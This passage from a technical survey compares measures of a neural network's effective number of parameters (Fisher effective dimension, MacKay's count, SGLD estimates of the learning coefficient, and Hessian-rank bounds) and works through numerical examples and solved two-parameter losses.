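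Rescaling the matrix also makes d_eff depend on the number of redundant parameters. In the sum model with d = 1,000, the one nonzero eigenvalue equals the trace, which rescaling sets to 1,000. At n = 50,000 this gives d_eff = 2.05, compared with 1.00 for the equivalent one-parameter model, although both models fit only a slope.

Abbas and colleagues used the measure to compare quantum and classical networks with 40 parameters, four inputs and two outputs. They sampled 100 parameter settings uniformly and computed the Fisher eigenvalues at each. Most of the classical networks' eigenvalues were around 10⁻¹⁴, with a few very large ones, while the quantum network's were much more even. The quantum network had the highest effective dimension at every n they considered. In a separate test with eight parameters, it also reached a lower loss within 100 training steps. A high effective dimension counts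 as an advantage here because the measure indicates how many functions the model can express before any training.

### The effective dimension of a trained network

An average over the whole parameter space cannot distinguish a network that has learned a pattern from one of the same architecture that has memorised noise. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (Abbas, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore restricts the average to a ball around the trained weights and rescales the Fisher matrix by its average trace within that ball. For a fixed ball, the large-n limit is the highest rank of the Fisher matrix inside it. If the rank drops exactly at the trained solution, the limit does not reflect the drop, because nearby points have higher rank.

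They tested this local version on networks with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In one experiment they increased the number of hidden units, and the local effective dimension, plotted as a fraction of the number of parameters, fell together with the generalisation error. The falling ratio shows that a smaller share of the parameters is active, but the number of active parameters may still have risen. In the sum model, going from one parameter to a thousand lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.002 without changing the functions the model can produce.

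The second experiment avoids this problem by holding network size fixed, at about 10⁵ parameters for MNIST and 10⁷ for CIFAR-10. Abbas and colleagues replaced between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random ones, and trained each network to zero training loss or for 600 passes through the data, whichever came first. Both the local effective dimension and the generalisation error rose with the share of random labels. This is better evidence that the measure reflects the complexity of a particular solution. However, memorising noise is an extreme change, and the result doesn't show that the measure can rank networks trained on real labels.

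The accompanying theorem bounds the gap between training and test loss throughout the ball. The bound on the failure probability includes a factor s^(d_eff/2) for the number of boxes, which an exponential factor has to outweigh. Abbas and colleagues evaluate the bound for an MNIST network with about 10⁵ parameters, a ball of radius 1/√n and c = 0.003. The effective dimension is 23,474 at n = 500,000 and rises to 33,933 at ten million, though MNIST has only 60,000 training images. At n = 500,000, they report −98,507 for the logarithm of the bound on the failure probability, but the printed inequality does not give this value. The box factor adds about 34,000 to the logarithm and the exponential factor subtracts only 0.44, so the bound is vacuous. The theorem also assumes that the centre of the ball is fixed in advance, whereas the centre found by training depends on the data.

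### Two scales and a layer-by-layer estimate

The proof of that bound requires the logarithm of the Fisher matrix to vary smoothly over the parameter space. Datres, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models*, point out that this keeps every eigenvalue above some positive minimum, which excludes overparameterised networks. They require only the matrix itself to vary smoothly. Their proof divides the parameter space into cubes of side r^ζ and covers each cube with balls of radius r, measured by the Fisher matrix. With r below 1 and ζ from 0 up to but not including 1, the two-scale effective dimension is

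d_ζ(r) = ζd + log(average over w of det(I + r^(ζ−1) F̂(w)^½)) / log(1/r)

The first term counts a fraction ζ of the parameters regardless of curvature. As r goes to zero, the total approaches ζd plus (1 − ζ) times the highest Fisher rank. The theorem bounds the gap between training and test loss by a constant times (log n/(cn))^(3/8), with a failure probability that depends on d_ζ. It requires ζ to be at least 2/3, so the dimension in the bound is at least two-thirds of the parameter count, which means at least 667 for the sum model with d = 1,000. Datres and colleagues note that they can guarantee an informative bound only for underparameterised models. All their experiments use ζ = 0, which the theorem does not cover.

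Their layer-by-layer version needs less computation. They add a small amount of Gaussian noise to each layer's output, which gives the Fisher matrix one block per layer and zeros elsewhere. Its determinant is then the product of the block determinants. Because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, adding up the average log-determinants of the layers gives a lower bound on d_ζ. This bound was indistinguishable from the full value for a network with 976 parameters on Covertype, a forestry dataset, and extremely close to it for a convolutional network with 4,493 parameters on MNIST.

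The noise removes some of the redundancy that an effective parameter count should detect. For example, a two-layer model that predicts w₂w₁x depends only on the product of its weights, so its Fisher matrix has rank 1. If the model also includes the noisy output of the first layer, its distribution depends on w₁ separately, and the rank rises to 2. The lower bound can therefore be close to the two-scale dimension of the noisy model even when the original network has fewer effective parameters.

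Datres and colleagues then compared three networks of 976 to 1,007 parameters on Covertype. The one with a two-unit bottleneck had the lowest dimension, although it was not the smallest. The network with one hidden layer had a higher dimension than the one with three at larger r, but a lower dimension at smaller r. The order of their training losses also reversed, with the shallower network reaching the lower loss on 10,000 examples and the deeper one on 100,000. This supports using the measure to predict which architecture will fit its training data best, but the experiment did not test how the measure relates to generalisation.

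### Other ways to set the scale

Curvature can change so much during training that a fixed cut-off becomes hard to interpret. Wang and Roberts (2023), in *SANE*, replace MacKay's cut-off with a constant times the second-largest Hessian eigenvalue. They avoid the largest eigenvalue because it tends to rise and oscillate when the learning rate is high. Rescaling the whole Hessian leaves their count unchanged, but the constant in the cut-off is still a free choice.

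*Fisher Width* (2026) eliminates the constant by defining the effective Fisher dimension as the trace of the Fisher matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue. This dimension equals d when all the eigenvalues are equal. It is only 1.11 for the example spectrum, because it weights each direction by its curvature divided by the largest curvature, however well the data determine that direction. The paper uses this dimension in place of the number of parameters in a local generalisation bound.

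The other recent proposal, *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025), defines the dimension as 2I/log n, where I is the mutual information between the parameters and the data under the prior, meaning the average amount one learns about the parameters from the data. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, I equals MacKay's Occam penalty, ½ Σ log(1 + n·h_i/α). For the example spectrum at n = 50,000 and α = 100, the penalty is 10.43 and the dimension is 1.93.

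MacKay's count, N_eff, is 4.14 with the same settings because it measures the current growth rate of the information. It is exactly the derivative of 2I with respect to log n. Dividing 2I by log n instead gives something closer to an average growth rate since the first example, including the period when the data had not yet determined the shallower directions. The effective dimension of Abbas and colleagues also divides a log-determinant by the logarithm of a scale, and it converges slowly for the same reason.

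Unlike the other counts, mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one change of parameters, provided the prior changes with them. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that Hessian counts lack this invariance. Scaling all the weights by the same factor does not affect the rescaled Fisher matrix, but doubling the weights into a rectified linear unit and halving those out of it does.

### The counts on the same spectrum

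The table below gives each count at n = 50,000 for the five-eigenvalue example alone, with 1,000 added directions of curvature 0.00002, and with 1,000 added directions that are exactly flat. The calculations treat the matrix as constant, so averaging over parameter space does not change the counts.

| Count | Cut-off or scale | Where it applies | Five directions | With 1,000 shallow | With 1,000 flat |
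|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacKay | α/n, α = 100 | Trained weights | 4.14 | 14 | 4.14 |
| Yang and colleagues | ε/(2(n − 1)), ε = 300 | Trained weights | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Abbas and colleagues | Mean eigenvalue/s, c = 1 | Whole space or a ball | 2.91 | 135 | 6.67 |
| Datres and colleagues, ζ = 0 | Mean eigenvalue × r², r = 0.037 | Whole space | 3.16 | 239 | 6.72 |
| *Fisher Width* | None | One parameter setting | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
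| *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* | Prior, α = 100 | Average over the prior | 1.93 | 2.85 | 1.93 |

The shallow directions barely affect some of the counts and dominate others. They make up most of the two box-counting totals because these counts rescale each eigenvalue relative to the mean, which a thousand nearly flat directions lower by a factor of about 200. Even exactly flat directions raise these totals above the true rank of 5. Datres and colleagues also take the square root of the Fisher matrix, which gives small eigenvalues more weight. In the original example, the smallest eigenvalue counts as 0.14 of a parameter in their measure and 0.04 in Abbas and colleagues' measure.

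These differences matter in practice because researchers often compute only part of the spectrum. Maddox and colleagues estimate MacKay's count from the leading eigenvalues, reasoning that the many eigenvalues close to zero add little. In the second case above, computing only the five largest eigenvalues would miss most of the total. Wang and Roberts found a related problem during unstable training, when MacKay's count rose almost to the number of eigenvalues they had computed. An estimate from part of the spectrum cannot exceed that number, even if the remaining eigenvalues would add to the count.

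### Negative eigenvalues and the choice of matrix

Training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, so the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which cause problems for each count. An eigenvalue between −z and 0 lowers MacKay's sum, while one below −z adds more than one parameter to it. A log-determinant can require the logarithm of a negative number. The threshold count of Yang and colleagues avoids both problems by using absolute values, but it counts directions in which the loss curves steeply downward as determined by the data.

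A two-parameter example shows where negative curvature comes from. The model predicts w₁w₂ for a target of 1, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = w₂ = 0, the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the threshold count is 2 for any threshold up to 1. Yet changing either weight alone leaves the prediction at zero. The curvature here comes entirely from the prediction error multiplied by the second derivative of the model. At the minimum w₁ = w₂ = 1, the error is zero, the Hessian eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the count is 1.

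The Gauss–Newton matrix omits the Hessian's prediction-error term, so in the example it is zero at the origin and equals the Hessian at the minimum. For squared error and for cross-entropy with the usual softmax output, it is also the Fisher matrix. Wang and Roberts cite work by Papyan that attributes the few large Hessian eigenvalues to the Gauss–Newton part and the many small ones, both positive and negative, to the omitted term. In a large network, a count with a low cut-off may therefore change considerably when one matrix replaces the other.

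The Fisher matrix does not use the training labels, so it measures how sensitive the predictions are to the weights even where the model fits badly. In the random-label experiments, the labels could therefore affect the Fisher-based dimension only by changing the weights that training reached.

When the model is wrong about the data, neither matrix alone determines the statistical error. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, use an effective dimension that combines the Hessian H with the covariance G of the loss gradient across real examples:

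p* = trace(H^(−½) G H^(−½))

If the model matches the true distribution, G equals H and p* is the full number of parameters. p* therefore measures the effect of misspecification and does not discount shallow directions. In a linear regression with five parameters that assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 2, G is twice H and p* is 10. The definition requires an invertible Hessian, which excludes models with exactly flat directions.

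## Calculation in a quadratic basin: when the two counts agree

MacKay's count has a formula in terms of eigenvalues, but for most trained networks nobody knows a formula for the learning coefficient, so researchers estimate it by perturbing the trained weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises. If the loss around the solution is exactly quadratic, this procedure returns half of MacKay's count, calculated at a cut-off that depends on the estimator's settings.

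### Estimating the learning coefficient by sampling

The method comes from Lau and colleagues. Around a trained solution w*, they sample weights from the density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (g/2)|w − w*|²)

The first term favours weights that fit the data well. An inverse temperature β below 1 weakens that preference, so the samples spread into regions of higher loss. The second term is a Gaussian pull of strength g towards w*, which stands in for the small ball in the definition of λ. The estimate is

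λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*))

If weights near w* fit almost as well as w* itself, λ̂ is low.

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, a value that Watanabe derived for estimating the free energy. In a rough calculation, the average of nL_n(w) at inverse temperature β is about nL_n(w*) + λ/β, and the free energy is about nL_n(w*) + λ log n. The two are equal when 1/β = log n, so sampling at that one temperature gives the free energy. Subtracting nL_n(w*) and dividing by log n then gives λ. When the Gaussian pull replaces the ball, the sampled average still matches the free energy of the modified problem to leading order. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the coefficient in that free energy equals λ, and they leave open what conditions g must satisfy.

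To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2)[−nβ∇L_m(w) + g(w* − w)] + noise

Here L_m is the average loss on a random batch of m examples, η is the step size, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in each coordinate. The chain of samples starts at w*. The user discards the early part, called the burn-in, and averages the loss over the rest. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step, so the method works for large networks.

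Using batches instead of the full dataset removes the formal guarantee that the samples follow the intended density. Furman and Lau tested the effect of this in a network with two hidden layers of 20 rectified linear units. For datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, SGLD gave almost the same estimates as a standard sampler that uses full gradients. Both samplers used the same β, so the agreement shows that using batches had little effect on the estimates, but not that either estimate equals λ.

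Estimates of the learning coefficient can be tested on deep linear networks, because Aoyagi has derived an exact formula for their global learning coefficient. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in succession, with no nonlinearity in between. Lau and colleagues randomly generated over 500 of them, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and λ̂ closely followed the theoretical values. However, the theoretical value is the smallest coefficient among all the best solutions, whereas the sampler measures the coefficient at one randomly chosen solution. *From Global to Local* (2025) resolves this mismatch by calculating the local coefficient at particular solutions, although the calculation becomes infeasible for larger networks.

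### The estimate for a quadratic loss

Suppose now that the loss is exactly L_n(w*) + ½ Σ h_i u_i², where u_i is the distance from w* along principal direction i. The sampling density splits into independent Gaussians, one for each direction, with variance 1/(nβh_i + g). The average rise in loss from direction i is half the curvature times this variance, or ½h_i/(nβh_i + g). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

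λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + g) = ½ Σ h_i/(h_i + g/(nβ))

This sum is exactly ½N_eff(z) with cut-off z = g/(nβ). *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives a more general version of the sum in matrix form but does not connect it to MacKay. The connection follows from comparing the two formulas.

If β = 1 and g equals MacKay's prior precision α, the cut-offs are the same and λ̂ is half his count. The main difference is that MacKay chose α by maximising the evidence, whereas users choose g to keep the sampler under control. The pull is also towards w* instead of towards zero, as it is in MacKay's prior.

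For linear regression, the match can also be explained through the model's predictions. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) notes that MacKay's count equals the posterior variance of the model's prediction, divided by the noise variance and summed over the training inputs. Moving the weights away from the best fit raises the total loss by the sum of the squared changes in prediction, divided by twice the noise variance. At β = 1, the average rise is therefore half of MacKay's count.

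### Two slopes of the same curve

The reason for the agreement is more general than the Gaussian calculation. Write t for nβ, the weight that the sampling density gives to the data, and define

C(t) = −log (average of exp(−t[L_n(w) − L_n(w*)]))

where the average is over weights drawn from the Gaussian pull alone. C(t) is the complexity part of the free energy, and it grows as the data rule out more of the region around w*. Its derivative with respect to t is the average rise in loss under the sampling density. Its slope against log t is t times that rise, which is λ̂. This is true for any loss, quadratic or not.

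In a quadratic basin, C(t) is MacKay's Occam penalty with t in place of n and g in place of α, and its slope against log t is ½N_eff, half of MacKay's effective parameter count. In a singular model, C(t) grows like λ log t for large t, apart from a log log t term, so its slope approaches λ as t increases. Both λ̂ and ½N_eff are slopes at a finite data weight rather than this limit.

For a quadratic loss, the cut-off goes to zero as t grows with g fixed. Each direction with positive curvature then contributes one half, so λ̂ approaches half the Hessian rank. This equals λ only if the loss is exactly flat along the remaining directions.

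### The example spectrum

The five eigenvalues used to illustrate MacKay's count were 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with n = 50,000. Setting β = 1/log n gives β = 0.092 and nβ = 4,621. With g = 100 the cut-off is 0.022, and the estimate is

λ̂ = ½(0.998 + 0.979 + 0.822 + 0.316 + 0.044) ≈ 1.58

With g = 1, the cut-off is 0.00022 and λ̂ is 2.40. The true λ is 2.5 in both cases because all five directions are quadratic.

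The temperature accounts for part of the shortfall at g = 100. At β = 1, λ̂ would be 2.07, half of MacKay's count of 4.14. Lowering β to 1/log n has the same effect as cutting the dataset from 50,000 examples to 4,621. With β = 1/log n, λ̂ comes within 2% of 2.5 only once n reaches about 17 million at g = 100, or about 120,000 at g = 1.

Many shallow directions make the gap much larger. If the basin also has 1,000 directions with curvature 0.00002, the true λ is 502.5, but λ̂ is 2.04 at g = 100 and 44.7 at g = 1. The true value may not be the better description of what the model has learned from 50,000 examples, because the data have barely constrained the shallow directions. λ counts them in full only because it describes the limit of unlimited data.

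### Curvature, scale and parameterization

Multiplying the loss by a constant changes every h_i and λ̂, but not λ. Doubling the loss has the same effect on λ̂ as halving g. Changing the units of the weights also changes λ̂. If the new units make the weights' numerical values ten times larger, every curvature falls by a factor of 100. With g = 1, this lowers λ̂ in the five-direction example from 2.40 to 1.58, although the model and its predictions are the same.

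Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of parameters doesn't change λ. Near the solution, it multiplies the volume of the low-loss region by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which cannot alter the exponent. They point out that the volume at a fixed tolerance can change. An estimate made at a finite temperature and a fixed g can also change.

Furman and Lau nevertheless found that λ̂ stayed the same when they rescaled the weights around rectified linear units, provided the sampler used suitable preconditioning, which adjusts the step size separately for different weights. If the steps are small, a fixed preconditioner changes how quickly the sampler explores but not the density it samples from. It can therefore correct for slow movement along badly scaled directions, but the pull still depends on how the weights are scaled. In a quadratic basin, λ̂ would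 stay the same under rescaling if the directions that matter were well above the cut-off both before and after.

When the pull g is much larger than every nβh_i, λ̂ measures total curvature and no longer counts directions. The samples then spread equally in all directions with variance 1/g, and λ̂ ≈ nβ × trace(H)/(2g), where H is the Hessian. Lau and colleagues derive essentially the same expression for an older flatness measure, which adds equal Gaussian noise to every weight. In the five-direction example, g = 1,000,000 gives λ̂ = 0.025, about 90% of which comes from the steepest direction.

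A slightly negative eigenvalue lowers both λ̂ and MacKay's count. If h_i is below −g/(nβ), the pull toward w* is too weak to hold the samples, and they move away until the loss is no longer quadratic. Lau and colleagues report negative estimates when w* is not near a minimum or when the chain moves into a region of lower loss. A stronger pull or a shorter chain can prevent this, but the sampler then explores less of the region around w*.

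### Chain length and step size

The quadratic formula assumes that the sampler has reached equilibrium. A chain that starts at w* spreads out gradually, and after T small steps its variance along direction i is

[1 − exp(−ηT(nβh_i + g))] / (nβh_i + g)

The exponential soon vanishes along steep directions, leaving the equilibrium variance. The variance along shallow directions is still about ηT, as in a random walk, because neither the loss nor the pull has had time to affect it much. A short chain therefore acts much like a stronger pull, with strength roughly 1/(ηT).

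This effect can be large at the settings researchers use. Lau and colleagues used g = 1, η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and chains of about 3,000 steps for ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. They kept the last 10% of each chain. With these settings 1/(ηT) is about 1,700, so the length of the chain limits the spread far more than the pull does. On the five-direction spectrum, such a chain would give λ̂ ≈ 1.1 instead of 2.40. The estimate would rise by only 0.02 over the last 300 steps, so a plot of the loss would look almost level. The chain would need about 2.7 million steps to come within 5% of equilibrium along the shallowest direction.

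ResNet18 has a different spectrum, so we cannot use this calculation to determine how far its estimates were from equilibrium. The calculation does support Lau and colleagues' warning that even a slow upward drift in the loss can mean a serious underestimate. Their success with deep linear networks may be partly due to easier conditions, since the inputs ranged from −10 to 10 and most weight matrices had entries of variance one, which tends to make the nonzero curvatures large.

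Large steps cause the opposite error. In a quadratic basin, a finite step size multiplies the variance along direction i by 1/(1 − η(nβh_i + g)/4), which inflates the contribution of the steepest directions. Cai checked this on the one-parameter loss u², for which λ = ½. The calculation predicted 0.526 at one step size and 0.556 at twice that size, and the sampler gave 0.528 and 0.555. Lau and colleagues found that larger networks usually needed smaller steps, and therefore longer chains. To choose the step size, they calculate how often a sampler that corrects its numerical errors would accept the proposed moves, and aim for 90% to 95%.

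*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) instead checks for a range of step sizes over which λ̂ hardly changes. In a quadratic basin, such a plateau shows that few eigenvalues lie near the effective cut-off. Many more may still lie below it, and a longer chain would pick them up. If the eigenvalues spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, as Yang and colleagues found in networks trained on typical data, the formula predicts that λ̂ rises steadily with step size, with no clear plateau.

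### An estimate from the variance of the loss

The estimate also depends on the reference loss L_n(w*), and an error in it is multiplied by nβ. Imai proposed an alternative in 2019 that needs no reference, because it uses the spread of the sampled losses instead of their average:

λ̂_var = (nβ)² × variance of L_n(w) over the samples

Imai proved that this converges to λ in singular models when β is a constant divided by log n. It comes from the second derivative of C(t), just as the estimate from the mean comes from the first. For a quadratic loss, the variance of ½h_i u_i² is half the square of h_i/(nβh_i + g), so

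λ̂_var = ½ Σ [h_i/(h_i + g/(nβ))]²

Squaring the fractions reduces the weight of directions near or below the cut-off. For the example spectrum, the estimate from the variance is 1.37 at g = 100 and 2.31 at g = 1, compared with 1.58 and 2.40 from the mean. Adding the 1,000 shallow directions at g = 100 raises the estimate from the mean by 0.46 and the estimate from the variance by less than 0.001.

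For any loss, the gap between the two estimates, λ̂ − λ̂_var, is the rate at which λ̂ changes with the logarithm of nβ. The gap of 0.21 at g = 100 means that raising nβ by 10% would raise λ̂ by about 0.02. If both estimates come from the same well-converged chain and differ substantially, λ̂ is still changing with temperature.

In practice, researchers usually evaluate the loss on batches, and the random differences between batches add to the variance. In one of Cai's tests on the loss u², this noise raised the estimate to 6.8. Cai corrects for it by evaluating the loss on several batches at each sampled setting of the weights, estimating the noise from how much the results differ, and subtracting it. The corrected estimate was 0.58, close to the 0.55 expected at that step size.

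### When the solution is not a minimum

Researchers often apply these estimators during training, when the gradient of the loss is not zero. Cai calculates the effect for a loss that is exactly linear around w*, with gradient s. The samples drift downhill, and the estimates are

λ̂ = −(nβ)²|s|²/g and λ̂_var = (nβ)²|s|²/g

One estimate is negative and the other positive, even though there is no curvature. With nβ = 4,621, g = 100 and a gradient of length 0.01, they are −21.4 and +21.4, both far larger in magnitude than the contribution of the five quadratic directions.

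A slope causes less error when the loss also curves in that direction, especially in the variance estimate. Cai's general formula implies that a gradient of 0.01 along the direction with h_i = 0.1 lowers the mean estimate by 2.24 and raises the variance estimate by only 0.12. The main source of error in the variance estimate is therefore slopes along flat directions.

Cai then followed five small networks through 100 epochs (passes through the data) of training on MNIST, using both kinds of estimate:

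| Epoch | From the mean | From the variance, uncorrected | From the variance, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

The estimate from the mean was negative until about epoch 8, as the formula predicts for a network on a steep slope. The corrected variance reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 in all five networks, then rose by 28% to 39%. The uncorrected variance kept falling between epochs 40 and 100 because batch noise, which made up 78% of it at epoch 40, hid the rise.

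This is a good reason to remove the noise, but weaker evidence that the rise reflects growing complexity. When Cai removed the part of the loss changes that a straight slope explains, the late rise remained in only two of the five networks. The level of the estimate also depended heavily on the pull. When Cai varied its width, 1/√g, from half to four times the main setting, the corrected estimate at epoch 40 went from 65 to 840. The late rise depended less on the width, appearing in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width.

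### Temperature and localization in practice

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, note that researchers often use an inverse temperature β other than 1/log n because the sampler behaves better. They argue that this is valid because Watanabe's theorem also covers β = β₀/log n for other constants β₀. Many papers set the product nβ directly. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use nβ = 30 for networks trained on about 1,100 examples of modular addition, where β = 1/log n would give 160. For a single dataset, this is equivalent to choosing a different β₀. But if nβ stayed at 30 as the dataset grew, the cut-off would not shrink and λ̂ would not approach λ.

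The table applies settings from several papers to the five-direction spectrum. Those papers studied networks with other spectra, so the last column shows only how the choice of settings affects one fixed basin. It assumes that the sampler reaches equilibrium.

| Settings | nβ | g | Cut-off | λ̂ (true λ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1/log n, weak pull | 4,621 | 1 | 0.00022 | 2.40 |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00033 | 2.36 |
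| β = 1/log n, stronger pull | 4,621 | 100 | 0.022 | 1.58 |
| Cullen and colleagues | 30 | 5 | 0.17 | 1.14 |
| Chen and Murfet | 10 | 300 | 30 | 0.14 |

The second row also shows that the nominal cut-off can be misleading. With that paper's step size of 0.00005 and chains of 4,000 steps, the sampler would return about 1.2 for this spectrum instead of 2.36.

To handle this sensitivity, Cullen and colleagues keep the settings fixed across runs and treat the absolute values as meaningful only up to a scale that depends on the estimator. Lau and colleagues likewise rely on relative values for ResNet18, whose true λ is unknown. This is sensible, but changing the cut-off can change the order of the results as well as their scale. Suppose one basin has two directions of curvature 1 and another has ten of curvature 0.01. At a cut-off of 0.17, λ̂ is 0.86 for the first basin and 0.28 for the second,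 so the first looks more complex. At 0.00022, the values are 1.00 and 4.89, so the second looks more complex.

Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature β as a "resolution dial", and add that its effect on estimates for transformers had not been well studied. They break the distribution of text into patterns, such as one token following another, and order them by strength. They prove that, under certain assumptions, removing the weaker patterns from the data changes λ̂ by a bounded amount. Raising β makes the estimate sensitive to rarer patterns. This fits the quadratic formula, in which a higher β lowers the cut-off and so includes shallower directions.

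The theorem has limited implications for counting because they assume that g/(nβ) exceeds a bound on how fast the gradient of the loss can change. In a quadratic basin, this puts every eigenvalue below the cut-off, so each direction adds less than ¼ to λ̂ and counts as less than half a parameter. For the language model Pythia-6.9B, their settings give a cut-off of 30. They found no measured Hessian spectra for large transformers, but cite a largest eigenvalue of about 150 for a small image network. They suggest halving nβ and doubling g, which would raise the cut-off to 120 and make λ̂ even more like a measure of total curvature.

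At the scale of language models, the sampler may not measure the neighbourhood of the solution at all. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tests this on the final checkpoint of a trained model whose loss is 1.379 nats. Under the documented SGLD settings, the samples had an average loss of 10.562, about as bad as guessing uniformly among 39,000 tokens. When the loss gradient was removed, so that the sampler ignored the data, the average was 11.594. The typical weight matrix had moved by almost five times the root-mean-square size of its entries. The sampler's pull back towards the checkpoint was far too weak to prevent this. Over the whole chain, it would have reduced the displacement by only about 0.002%.

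An estimate from such a chain mostly reflects how far random noise moved the weights. Much stronger localization (g = 1,000,000, step size 10⁻⁷) kept the average loss at 1.408. But with g that large, every direction whose nβh_i is well below a million lies in the regime where λ̂ measures total curvature.

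## Theorems and solved models: when the two counts differ

If a loss is exactly quadratic near its minimum, 2λ equals the Hessian rank, and MacKay's count approaches the same number as the cut-off falls. For other losses the counts can differ, but only within limits. At a minimum of an analytic population loss with d parameters,

N_eff(z) ≤ rank ≤ 2λ ≤ rank + (d − rank)/2

MacKay's count cannot exceed the rank, because each positive eigenvalue contributes less than 1 and each zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. The other two inequalities are harder to prove, since they compare second derivatives with a volume.

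### Lower and upper limits on 2λ

Muta and Imaizumi prove that the rank is at most 2λ using the splitting lemma, a standard result about the shape of functions near a minimum. Let r be the rank. Write u for the position along the r principal directions with positive curvature, and v for the position along the other d − r. For each small v, the loss has exactly one nearby lowest point in u, and as v varies these points trace out a valley floor. Measuring u from the valley floor and rescaling it turns the loss into

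L = L(w*) + |u|² + R(v)

The remainder R(v) is the height of the valley floor above the minimum. It is never negative, and its value, gradient and Hessian are all zero at the minimum. The change of coordinates is smooth and invertible, so it leaves λ unchanged. Dropping R(v) never raises the loss, so the low-loss region can only grow and the learning coefficient cannot rise. The remaining loss, |u|², has learning coefficient r/2, so λ is at least r/2.

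Bushnaq (2024), in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, proved the upper limit by finding a region of low loss that shrinks slowly as data accumulate. Along the valley floor, the loss cannot have a cubic term, because it would then fall below its minimum on one side. It therefore rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance. With n examples, moving a distance n^(−1/2) along the r directions in u and n^(−1/4) along the d − r directions in v changes the total loss by a bounded amount. The region these moves cover has a volume proportional to n^(−r/2 − (d−r)/4), so λ is at most r/2 + (d − r)/4. Bushnaq had not found this bound in the literature, but Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, had already proved it for losses that are sums of squares.

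Coefficients add when a loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, so by the splitting lemma the difference between 2λ and the rank is twice the coefficient of R(v). The two are equal only if the valley floor is exactly flat, in which case the minima near w* form a smooth surface with one dimension for each zero eigenvalue. If there are no zero eigenvalues, w* is an isolated minimum and both counts equal d.

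Bushnaq argues that the Hessian eigenvalues can therefore give a good idea of λ, especially when few of them are zero. But in an overparameterised network most of them are close to zero, so the limits on λ are too far apart to be much use. With a million weights and a Hessian rank of 3,000, 2λ could be anywhere from 3,000 to 501,500. One must also decide which computed eigenvalues to treat as zero, which again requires a cut-off.

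### Losses with two parameters

For a one-parameter loss w^k, with k even, the points with loss below ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/k). A direction of degree k therefore contributes 1/k to λ and 2/k to the parameter count 2λ, so a quadratic direction counts as one parameter, a quartic one as half a parameter, and a sixth-degree one as a third.

In the loss w₁² + w₂⁴, the quadratic direction adds ½ to λ and the quartic direction adds ¼, so 2λ = 1.5. The Hessian at the minimum has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so its rank is 1 and MacKay's count is below 1 at every cut-off. The data also constrain the quartic direction, but less tightly. A million examples confine w₁ to a range of about 0.001 and w₂ to about 0.03.

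A loss can rise quartically along a straight line without having a quartic direction in this sense. The loss (w₁ − w₂²)² also equals w₂⁴ along the w₂ axis, but it is zero everywhere on the parabola w₁ = w₂², and its Hessian rank and 2λ are both 1. Estimating λ from how the loss rises along individual Hessian eigenvectors can therefore give too high a value.

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has no second-order terms, so the Hessian at the origin is zero. With both parameters between −1 and 1, the region with loss below ε has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = ¼ and 2λ = ½. This loss comes from a very small network that Graziani (2026) considers in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*. Its one hidden unit raises its input to a power k, which gives the prediction b(ax)^k. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to b²a^(2k),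 and 2λ is 1/k. The case k = 2 is w₁²w₂⁴ with b = w₁ and a = w₂.

| Loss, at the origin | Hessian rank | 2λ | Upper limit on 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (w₁ − w₂²)² | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

For polynomials in two variables, a diagram often gives λ. Each term w₁^i w₂^j contributes the point (i, j) and every point above and to the right of it, and the diagram is the convex hull of all these points. If the diagonal enters this shape at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ in suitable coordinates. The diagonal enters at (4, 4) for w₁²w₂⁴ and at (4/3, 4/3) for w₁² + w₂⁴, correctly giving λ = ¼ and λ = ¾. For (w₁ − w₂²)², where λ is ½, the diagram wrongly gives ¾ unless a change of variable first straightens the parabola w₁ = w₂².

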